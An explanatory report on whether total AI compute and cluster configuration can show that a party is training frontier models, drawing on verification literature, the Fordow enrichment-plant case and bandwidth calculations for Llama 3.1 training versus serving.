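# Cluster configuration and total compute as evidence of frontier AI training

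## What would count as evidence of frontier training?

Total compute and cluster configuration are two kinds of physical evidence about who is training the most advanced AI models. Total compute is the combined capacity of all the AI chips a company or country holds, across all sites. Cluster configuration is how those chips are arranged: how many are at one site, how much power is supplied there, and the speed and layout of the links between them. A monitor, meaning a state, regulator or inspectorate that tries to learn how another party is using its chips, can examine either. Total compute is the more obvious measure, but configuration may reveal more about what the chips are for. Nuclear inspectors have similarly studied the layout of a centrifuge plant, as well as its size, for signs of what its owner wants the uranium for.

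At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In September, the United States and China had agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If either process produced a limit, states would need a way to check that others complied with it.

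### Chips, clusters and training

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Making and running a model both take vast amounts of arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding. An AI chip is a processor built for that arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count a mix of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-center chip) that would have the same total peak arithmetic speed.

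FLOP counts arithmetic operations and is the usual measure of a training run's size. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. If the chips averaged 40% of that peak, which is a plausible assumption, the run would take 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds, or a little under five months.

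Engineers assemble chips in nested groups. A node is one server with a few chips, often eight. A pod is a larger group of chips joined by very fast links. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs. Epoch AI puts its power draw at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack commonly uses in a data center that does no AI work. A cluster is many nodes or pods wired together to work on one job. The interconnect is the set of cables, switches and protocols that carry data between chips. It is normally fastest inside a pod, slower between pods, and slower again between buildings.

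Training sets a model's parameters. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, batch by batch. After each batch, the chips compute a gradient, a set of numbers that gives the adjustment for each parameter. The chips must pool these gradients before they continue, and this constant traffic is why training has needed faster links than serving a finished model does. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely.

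Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It includes both answering users' questions and generating the attempts during reinforcement learning. So even if a monitor established that most of a cluster's chips were doing inference on a given day, someone could still be training a model there.

A frontier training run is one whose compute is close to that of the largest runs of its time, so the threshold rises as those runs grow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is some fifty times higher. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year when Epoch AI wrote, and on that trend the largest run two years after Grok 4 would need around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 would by then indicate training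 well below the frontier. Any indicator stated as a fixed number of chips becomes outdated about as fast as frontier compute grows.

Two hypothetical companies each own 100,000 H100-equivalents, so their total compute is identical. One keeps all its chips on a single campus with one large power connection and fast links throughout. The other spreads them over a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each, connected by ordinary internet lines. Under the traditional view of training, only the company with the campus could repeat the Grok 4 run in five months, and a monitor who only counted chips could not tell the two companies apart.

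### Capability, activity and breach

A monitor may want to know whether a party could train a frontier model, whether it is doing so, and whether it is breaking a rule. Discussions of this evidence often conflate these questions, but a large cluster is much stronger evidence on some of them than on others.

Capability is the easiest thing to judge from hardware, and it is easier to rule out than to establish. A party with 1,000 H100s, running at the same assumed 40% of peak, would need about forty years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. A large stock of chips supports a more provisional conclusion, because the owner also needs data, software, people who can keep a run of that size going, and a way to connect the chips so they can work on one model. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, gives the general case for starting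 with hardware. Large-scale development takes up physical space in data centers, so outsiders can detect it more easily than they can detect data or algorithms. It can also be measured by operations per second, memory, or how devices connect to each other. The last of these is configuration, but the brief does not compare its value as evidence with that of the other measures.

It is harder to establish what a data center is being used for. Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute in a data center once it is running. The same facility can serve a chatbot to millions of people, run thousands of small experiments, or be rented to several tenants. Its use can also change over time. If a frontier training run lasts five months, the owner has seven months of the year for other work, so the question "is this party training a frontier model?" must be asked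 about a specific date or period.

Some kinds of observation can reveal a data center but not what its chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues sort their methods by what each could detect. Satellite images and customs records can provide evidence of facilities and hardware shipments. Energy monitoring might in principle also reveal a training run, but they warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Even an inspector inside the data center would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorized run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes a similar limit for tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that an inspectorate might fit to existing hardware. These could show how much energy the chips use and how they communicate over time, but not the content of the computation. The board is more hopeful about a coarser fact, the split of compute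 between training and inference, which it lists among the things that parties could verify now or in the near future.

Whether a large cluster is evidence of a violation depends on the rule. Wasil and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. If an agreement caps a data center's capacity or network speed, an oversized cluster is a violation however it is used. If an agreement instead caps the size of training runs or requires a license for them, the cluster is only a place where a violation could occur. No international agreement yet sets either kind of limit. Where frontier training is lawful, a large cluster is evidence of capability, not wrongdoing. For example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a publicly announced construction project that Epoch AI rates at more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4.

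Under a treaty, concealment could matter more than size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the inspector's job into two parts. The first is to check declared uses of large-scale compute, defined as thousands of AI chips used for several months. Inspectors would verify that the chips did what their owner reported and that the resulting models have the properties the rules require. The second is to establish that no undeclared uses exist, which means accounting for the work of every known data center and showing that nobody has a hidden one, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a possible treaty, proposes interviewing researchers, operators,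 technicians and vendors, partly because they may know of undeclared facilities or of sites whose configuration differs from the reported one. Under such a treaty, finding a large undeclared cluster would be serious even if its chips had never trained anything, while the same cluster would be unremarkable if properly declared.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a party's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation itself, or presume that it hides one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. They also note that a party may comply with a technical rule without serving its purpose. A developer who keeps every run below an agreed number of operations has obeyed the rule, but the resulting model may still be unsafe, and hardware evidence would not show this.

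### How far an indicator should move a monitor

Almost nothing that a monitor can see from outside is conclusive, so an indicator is useful if it shifts the odds that a site is doing frontier training. The standard measure of this shift is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the indicator if the site is doing frontier training, divided by the probability of seeing it if the site is not. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is worthless. For example, many AI data centers have backup diesel generators, but so do hospitals and ordinary data centers, so finding generators on a satellite image is almost no evidence of training.

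The rule for using the ratio, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is short:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. A monitor starts with a 10% probability that a party is carrying out a frontier training run. The indicator appears in 80% of cases where a party is doing so and in 20% of cases where it is not. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 such parties.

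| | Indicator seen | Indicator not seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run under way | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No frontier run | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The monitor sees the indicator in 260 cases, and 80 of those are real, so seeing it raises the probability from 10% to about 31%. Only 20 of the other 740 cases are real, so not seeing it lowers the probability to about 2.7%. The starting odds are 1 to 9. Seeing the indicator multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

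The probability is only 31%, even with an indicator that is "80% accurate", because parties without a frontier run are so much more numerous that false alarms among them outnumber the true cases. A monitor who wants to confirm a suspicion therefore gains far more from cutting false alarms than from catching the last few true cases. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would bring the probability after a sighting only to about 36%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 2% would bring it to about 82%. To rule a run out, the monitor instead needs an indicator that is almost never absent when a run is under way. Total compute and configuration might well differ in which of these two purposes they suit, and a single score for "quality of evidence" would hide that difference.

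The starting probability matters as much as the likelihood ratio. Given the same indicator, a monitor who started at 50% would end at 80%, while one who started at 1% would end just below 4%. Two governments can therefore agree about everything in a satellite photograph and still disagree about whether frontier training is taking place.

An indicator's likelihood ratio also depends on the comparison group. Among all the companies in a country, those that do not train frontier models very rarely have a 100,000-chip cluster, so the ratio is enormous. Among large cloud providers, many of which own such clusters to rent them out or to run finished models, the ratio might not be far above 1. The second comparison is usually the relevant one, because most companies in a country are not plausible candidates for frontier training.

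The probabilities also have to include the chance that the monitor notices what is there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI's public catalog of large AI sites accounts for 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalog should cover a larger share of frontier runs than that, since Epoch AI looked for the biggest and most visible facilities. Still, a party's absence from such a catalog would give a monitor who relied on it little reassurance.

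Several weak indicators can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Observing two independent indicators of the kind in the table would raise the probability from 10% to 64%. But a large power line and a large cooling plant are not independent indicators, because a building that draws that much power has to get rid of the heat whatever its computers are doing. Multiplying their ratios would count one fact twice. This is a good reason to mix sources that fail in different ways, and Baker and colleagues accordingly build their scheme from six largely independent layers, including security features in the chips, sensors attached to the chips, and whistleblowers. They class satellite images as a less robust supplement.

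The 80% is the hardest number to estimate. Only a handful of organizations have carried out a frontier run, most of them openly, and what they built reflects cost and convenience. A party with a reason to avoid attention may make different choices. Suppose that for such parties the indicator appears in only 40% of true cases, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. Seeing the indicator then raises the monitor's estimate from 10% to 18%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 7.7%.

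## What does the layout of a centrifuge plant reveal about its purpose?

Governments have already tried to judge a facility's purpose from its size and layout. The best-known case is Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant near the city of Qom. On 25 September 2009, President Barack Obama announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret and said that "the size and configuration of this facility is inconsistent with a peaceful program" (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). The plant did not yet contain any centrifuges. Inspectors followed it for more than fifteen years afterwards, while Iran changed its use several times, so there is now a good deal of evidence about how sound Obama's inference was.

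### How one plant can make reactor fuel or weapons material

Uranium comes in several isotopes, which are forms of an element with slightly different masses. The useful one, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons typically need about 90%. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules tend to move outward, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235.

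A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each step passes slightly richer gas to the next. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, a cascade had 164 machines in 2009. Higher enrichment requires more steps but the same kind of centrifuge. An operator can add steps by connecting the machines differently or by feeding the output of one cascade into another.

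Separative work, counted in separative work units (SWU), measures how much enriching a machine or plant can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* explains it with a pump of fixed power, which can lift a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water a long way. Similarly, a plant with a given capacity can enrich a large amount of uranium slightly, for a reactor, or a small amount greatly, for a bomb. Iran's first-generation centrifuges, called IR-1s, each delivered about 0.5 SWU a year, so 3,000 of them would deliver about 1,500 SWU a year.

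Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and a plant would have to remove all 142 to make it pure. At 3.5% enrichment, about 28 remain, and at 60%, fewer than one. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that producing a bomb's worth of 90% uranium would take about 6,400 separative work units (SWU) starting from natural uranium, but only 1,328 starting from 3.5% uranium. Part of the saving comes from assuming that the operator would leave more uranium-235 in the waste. A country with a stockpile of reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment that a bomb requires.

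### The argument from 3,000 centrifuges

After Obama's announcement, officials told reporters they believed the plant was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which they considered too few to make commercial sense but "the right size" for a bomb or two a year (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, Natanz, which Iran had sized to keep one nuclear power plant supplied with fuel, was designed for 54,000 centrifuges, or 18 times as many.

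Independent analysts agreed that Fordow could not sensibly fuel a power reactor. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists assessed its capacity in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. They calculated from inspectors' records of the uranium entering and leaving Natanz that each machine there was achieving only 0.44 SWU a year. At that rate, Fordow would need close to a century to produce one year's fuel for an ordinary large reactor. Even with machines ten times as productive, it would need nearly a decade.

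Estimates of how quickly the plant could make material for a bomb differed much more. The government's own Q&A gives about one weapon's worth a year, the lower end of what the officials told reporters. *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009), by Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programs, estimates two years per bomb, starting from natural uranium and at the rate the machines were actually achieving. Iran Watch said Iran would have to quadruple that rate to match the U.S. projection. That is true only of the upper end of the American range, since by Iran Watch's own figures doubling the rate would yield almost one bomb a year. Barzashka and Oelrich estimated an even longer time per bomb, over 3.4 years.

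These estimates differ partly because the analysts disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs. Iran Watch assumed 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Federation's researchers used the larger amount that inspectors treat as significant, which suits the simplest kind of bomb. Barzashka defended this choice in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, arguing that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design. Any time saved on enrichment would be spent designing the weapon and, almost certainly, conducting a test that the world would notice.

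The other disagreement was over how much the centrifuges would produce. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, objected that Natanz's output at the time almost certainly understated what Fordow would achieve, because Iran was learning from experience. Their organization, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that Fordow could produce up to twice as much weapons-grade uranium as the Federation had calculated, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

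The critics turned out to be largely right on this point. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, put the average output of IR-1 machines before 2016 at about 0.8 SWU a year, nearly double the Federation's figure. At that rate, 3,000 machines would need about 16 months per bomb on Iran Watch's assumptions, close to the official estimate of one a year. The same correction would cut the time needed to produce a year's reactor fuel from close to a century to about fifty years, which is still far too slow for a power program. The size of the plant was therefore very strong evidence against a power program but much weaker evidence for a bomb program, because the bomb estimate depended on details that nobody outside Iran knew well. The U.S. government acknowledged in *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* that it did not know what type of centrifuge Iran intended to install.

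Obama mentioned configuration as well as size, but the reasons officials published were mostly the number of machines, the secrecy, and the location in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base. The officials did not claim to know how Iran would connect the cascades. The Q&A says only that Iran could configure the plant to produce weapons-grade uranium or use it for centrifuge research.

### Too small for what?

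Ruling out power-reactor fuel does not prove that a plant is military, because it could have another purpose. Barzashka and Oelrich argued in Nuclear Engineering International that Fordow suited neither a commercial nor a military program well. It would have needed more than three years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which was too slow for a government trying to build a weapon before others could react. Iran could have cut this to about a year by starting with low-enriched uranium from Natanz, but inspectors were monitoring that stock and would almost certainly have noticed its removal before Iran had enough material for a bomb.

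They suspected that Fordow made sense only as part of something larger. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich wrote that Iran might have planned several covert plants, of which only Fordow had been discovered. Within days of their original article, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. If Fordow was one of several, nobody could judge its purpose from its own capacity, and the combined capacity of all the plants would have been more informative than a close study of one site.

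Iran said Fordow was a backup that would let enrichment continue if someone bombed Natanz. Barzashka and Oelrich thought the plant was too small for this as well, but they noted that countries threatened Natanz because of its potential to make bombs, not because it might make reactor fuel. A backup meant to deter such an attack would have to preserve that potential, so Iran would size it for weapons production, and it could look the same as a bomb plant even if Iran never intended to build a bomb.

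The two researchers also objected to using commercial sense as a test of peaceful purpose. Iran's government ran the program and was willing to pay for prestige and energy independence, so a plant that made no economic sense could still be peaceful. This seems right, although it does not explain why Iran built the plant in secret. The American intelligence agencies were also more cautious than Obama's sentence suggests. According to the Q&A, they still judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and did not think that Fordow in itself contradicted this.

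Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on Iran policy, takes the other side in *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant* (2025). He calls Obama's sentence factual and even an understatement, since Iran built the plant in secret and made it large enough to support weapons production within a year. He concludes that Fordow was at least a hedge that kept the option of a bomb open. This fits the evidence better than the claim that Iran had definitely decided to build a bomb or the claim that the plant was only meant to make fuel. Nephew's conclusion is about capability, and it relies on the plant's secrecy as much as its size.

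### Checking a plant against its declared design

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations system, usually starts with a government's own description of a plant rather than guessing what the plant is for. The government must complete a questionnaire about the design, and inspectors check the building and equipment against its answers. The IAEA calls this design information verification and repeats it during construction and operation, because the plant may stop matching its declaration.

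Inspectors first examined the layout of Fordow on 26 and 27 October 2009, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). They visited every area of the plant, photographed the cascade piping, took environmental samples, and assessed the design, configuration and capacity of its systems. They confirmed that Iran was building the plant for sixteen cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges in total, which matched both Iran's declaration and information from other governments. Many of the pipes, cables and centrifuge mountings were in place, but Iran had not yet connected them or brought in any centrifuges.

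The IAEA still had questions about the plant's purpose, even though the layout matched Iran's declaration exactly and inspectors knew it in far more detail than any satellite could have provided. They asked to meet the project manager and the designers and to see the original drawings. They also questioned the chronology, because Iran dated the start of the enrichment plant to the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran answered that it had converted one of several protected sites that already existed.

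According to the Q&A, American officials had watched Fordow for several years before they reached high confidence, in 2009, that it was even an enrichment plant. A tunnel entrance can belong to many kinds of facility, and Iran had started installing the infrastructure for centrifuges only that year.

Design verification depends on states being required to declare their plants. The IAEA held that Iran had to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, while Iran maintained that this rule had stopped applying to it in 2007. Iran first told the agency about Fordow on 21 September 2009, four days before Obama's announcement. The agency said that the late declaration reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants. Finding that Fordow's layout matched its declared design could not restore that confidence, because the match was not evidence about other sites.

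### Same halls, different uses

The plant changed after inspectors saw it in 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) reported that Iran had changed its plans by the following year. *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), records the changes of 2011 and 2015, and the IAEA's later reports cover the rest.

| Year | Planned or actual use of Fordow |
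|---|---|
| 2009 | Sixteen cascades, for enrichment up to 5% |
| 2010 | Twelve cascades, with the space for the other four given over to research and development |
| 2011 | Enrichment up to 20% |
| 2015 | Under a deal with six world powers, no uranium enrichment; 1,044 centrifuges remain in a research center |
| 2019 | Enrichment resumes |
| 2022 | Enrichment up to 60% |

Some of these changes involved removing or installing centrifuges, which takes time and is hard to hide from inspectors who visit regularly. Others involved only the connections between existing machines. In November 2022, Iran declared that it would connect two cascades of its more advanced IR-6 centrifuges, each with 166 machines, to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Inspectors confirmed on 22 November that it was doing so.

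The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1 February 2023) reports that inspectors arrived unannounced on 21 January 2023 and found the connections between the two cascades substantially different from those Iran had declared. Iran said it had made the change on 16 January, after inspectors had left the plant earlier that day. The cascades were still enriching uranium from 5% to up to 60%, as before, so the IAEA's complaint was that Iran had not declared the change in advance, which it said was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement.

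The inspectors recognized the change because they could compare what they saw with a declared layout, and they found it within five days because they visited often. With yearly visits, Iran could have switched the connections and then reversed the change without anyone noticing. The IAEA's report of 1 February dates Iran's corrected declaration to 25 January, but later reports date it to 25 February. The 1 February report could not have described a declaration made on 25 February, so Iran probably submitted two updates.

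The day after they found the new connections, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the enriched product leaves the cascades. According to the next IAEA report, also called *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) and dated 28 February, the samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, well above the declared 60% and close to weapons grade. Iran replied that enrichment levels might have fluctuated unintentionally when it started making 60% uranium in November, or while it was replacing a feed cylinder. On 26 February, inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November and found uranium enriched to no more than 60%.

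By the end of March, the agency had compared Iran's operating data with its own measurements. The IAEA (2023) reported in May that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran had collected material above 60%, but it would not confirm that nothing was missing until it had evaluated its annual inventory of the plant. The sample from the cylinder was strong evidence that Iran was not beginning to make weapons-grade uranium, because it came from the material Iran had kept, while the particles might have come from a brief fluctuation. Someone who knew only about the new connections and the particles could easily have concluded that Iran was beginning to make it.

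### How far the analogy carries over to AI

An AI cluster resembles an enrichment plant in that its capacity can be put to different uses. Total compute corresponds roughly to separative work. The owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents can use them to answer a vast number of short questions or for a single training run, much as a plant operator can enrich a lot of uranium slightly or a smaller amount to a high level. Connections matter in both cases. Without pipes between them, 3,000 centrifuges would produce a lot of very slightly enriched uranium, and without links between them, 100,000 chips could not train one model together.

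Fordow looked suspicious because it was small, whereas a monitor looking for frontier AI training would look for a large cluster. A power program needs far more separative work than a weapons program, so a plant can be too small for the first but large enough for the second. No comparable range of sizes is known for AI. Serving a popular model to millions of people can occupy as many chips as training one, so a monitor who finds a large cluster cannot rule out ordinary business the way analysts ruled out reactor fuel. A closer parallel would be a cluster with an expensive feature that its owner would need for training but not for serving users.

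Rearrangement is also easier in AI. At Fordow, Iran had to alter physical connections, and inspectors could see the result. In a data center, an operator can use software to move thousands of chips from inference to training without touching a cable. The cables and switches look the same whichever job is running, so an inspector who did the equivalent of the October 2009 visit at a data center, checking every rack against a declared design, would learn a lot about what the cluster could do but little about what it was running.

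A low-enrichment plant can still be used to make weapons-grade uranium, and better centrifuges and a more enriched stockpile let it do so faster. Lincy and Milhollin's figures imply that Fordow had about 2,260 working centrifuges in May 2025, fewer than the 3,000 in the original design, but with about six times the output that 3,000 machines would have had in 2009. By then Iran also had a stock of uranium enriched to 60% to start from. In June 2025, a few days before American aircraft bombed the plant, Nephew estimated that it could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within five to six days. Estimates in 2009 had ranged from six months to over three years. A rule based on the number of centrifuges would not have detected this change, and a rule based on the number of chips would have the same weakness.

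A trained model is the closest thing in AI to a stock of enriched uranium, because someone who has one can continue training from there instead of starting again. But uranium is much easier to track, because inspectors can compare the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves. In its 2009 report, the IAEA did this for almost a year of operation at Natanz. Of the 10,412 kilograms of uranium gas that went in, 814 kilograms came out as enriched product and 9,080 kilograms as waste, and the remaining 518 kilograms was mostly gas still in the equipment. A model is a file that can be copied while leaving the original intact, so inspectors could never be sure they had accounted for every copy.

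### What would an AI inspector sample?

The IAEA did not have to rely on layout alone at either Iranian site, because enrichment produces material that inspectors can sample. At Natanz, where Iran had declared that it would stay below 5%, samples in 2009 showed particles enriched to as much as 4.4%. The IAEA (2010) later concluded, from samples taken since February 2007 and other checks, that the plant had operated as declared. These samples are good evidence because a laboratory can measure the level of enrichment, which is what the rule limits. Particles also persist. If Iran's first explanation of the 83.7% particles is right, inspectors found traces in January of something that had happened in November, when nobody from the agency was watching.

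Computation leaves no comparably convenient evidence. A training run turns electricity into heat, and neither can be measured afterwards. A meter could record them during the run, but the readings would not show what the chips had computed.

Inspectors could test the finished model, which may be the most direct way to check a rule about what models can do. Testing is a poorer check on a rule about the size of training runs, because inspectors cannot read the number of training operations from the model's parameters and would have to estimate it from the model's size and abilities. They would also see only the model that the owner handed over, whereas at Fordow inspectors took the samples themselves, from equipment that Iran had been using.

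The closest equivalent would probably be a record made during the computation. Wasil and colleagues suggest chips that keep activity logs. Alternatively, a trusted device could store small parts of the work, which inspectors could later repeat on their own chips to check whether the results match the job the owner declared. Either could provide evidence of past activity, as the particles did. But uranium particles settle on surfaces whether or not anyone has planned an inspection, whereas someone would have to install this equipment before the training began and ensure that the owner couldn't tamper with it.

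Swabs and logs cannot help at a site that inspectors have not found. Iran had been building Fordow for at least two years before it told the IAEA, and during that time every sample from Natanz could have been clean.

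## Why does training need faster links between chips than serving a model does?

Fast links between large groups of chips are the best candidate for a feature that AI data centers need for training but not for serving users. A finished model can be served from hundreds of copies that never communicate, because each user's question is independent of the others. When hundreds of copies are used to train a model, what they have learned has to be combined every few seconds, or they would become hundreds of different models. How much more training depends on fast links varies with how engineers divide the work and which links are measured.

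### How engineers divide one model among thousands of chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 100 billion parameters need about 200 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each, and that training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the model alone. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. Engineers therefore split the work across chips in several ways at once, and each way creates its own traffic between them.

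Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. In each training step, every copy computes a gradient on its share, and the copies average their gradients before updating their parameters. A gradient has one number per parameter, so this exchange is as large as the model, but it happens only once per step. Chips often average gradients by passing pieces of them around a ring. With *p* participants and a gradient of *M* bytes, each participant sends 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes, which approaches 2*M* as *p* grows.

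Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers, which process text in sequence, each taking in the previous layer's output. One group of chips holds the early layers, the next group holds the layers after those, and so on. Each group passes its results, called activations, to the next. To compute the gradient, the chips then work backward through the layers and send a similar amount of data the other way. Each group exchanges data only with its neighbors, so links between nodes are usually fast enough, although chips may sit idle while they wait for data.

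Tensor parallelism splits the large multiplications inside each layer across chips, which must combine their results before any of them can continue. This typically happens four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Engineers normally keep this traffic inside one node or pod, where the links are fastest.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks called experts. A small router sends each piece of the input to a few of them. When different chips hold different experts, the chips must communicate in every layer to send the inputs out and merge the results, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which describes such training in production, notes that spreading the experts out reduces the memory needed on each chip. Because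 the exchanges are frequent, engineers prefer fast links for them too, but a model with many experts may need several nodes.

Avesani and colleagues calculate the traffic when a small model with 128 million parameters is split among eight chips in three of these ways. A mini-batch is a part of a batch that the chips process at once.

| Form of parallelism | Data in each exchange | How often | Usual links |
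|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 256 MB of gradients | Once per step | Between nodes, across the cluster |
| Pipeline | 50 MB of activations, or of gradients for them | Once each way per mini-batch, between neighbors | Between nearby nodes |
| Tensor | 50 MB of activations, or of gradients for them | Every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds | Inside a node or pod |

If the chips used a ring for the tensor-parallel exchanges, each would send about 88 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, or 59 GB per second. A typical link between nodes in a large cluster carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, so even this tiny model would need more bandwidth than the link provides. Data parallelism on the same chips would average less than 1 GB per second per chip.

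Large training runs combine the methods. Falcon-180B, an example given by Epoch AI, was trained with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Meta used 16,384 H100s for most of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips (8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism), and there were 128 copies. Meta placed tensor parallelism inside the eight-chip servers and data parallelism outermost, because exchanging gradients can tolerate the longest delays.

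Chips in Meta's training cluster could communicate at full speed within groups of 3,072, but Meta installed only about a seventh of the capacity needed for full-speed communication between groups. A monitor who looked only for clusters with uniformly fast links would miss Meta's.

### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, estimate how far training and serving differ. They treat the 128 chips that hold one copy of Llama 3.1 405B as a pod and calculate how much data must cross the pod's boundary.

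The training estimate counts the gradients, which take up about 810 GB for 405 billion parameters at two bytes (16 bits) each. In each step, the pod sends its own gradients and receives the average across all pods, which is the same size. The length of a step follows from Meta's figures. Each batch was about 16.8 million tokens (words and pieces of words), and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Each chip averaged about 400 trillion operations per second.

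6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step

4.1 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.2 seconds per step

810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second, in each direction

When serving a model, only text has to cross the boundary. Meta reported that 16 chips could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so 128 chips might process 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them.

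40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85,000 bytes, or 85 KB, per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between pods as serving does.

Several of the assumptions make this gap look smaller than it is. Serving also involves writing answers, which is about five times slower than reading prompts, so its traffic per second is lower. Tokens also compress well, which would reduce that traffic further. In training, Meta averaged its gradients at 32 bits rather than 16, which doubles the traffic, and averaging them in a ring would nearly double it again.

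Other assumptions make the gap too large. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated from 16 chips to 128 and warn that a larger pod may serve more tokens per chip. They also counted only text. Developers can also use bigger batches, so the copies exchange gradients less often. *ByteScale* (2025) describes batches of 30 to 80 million tokens as common practice on clusters of about 10,000 chips. If Meta had used batches of 80 million tokens on the same hardware, each step would have lasted about five times as long, and average gradient traffic would have fallen below 30 GB per second.

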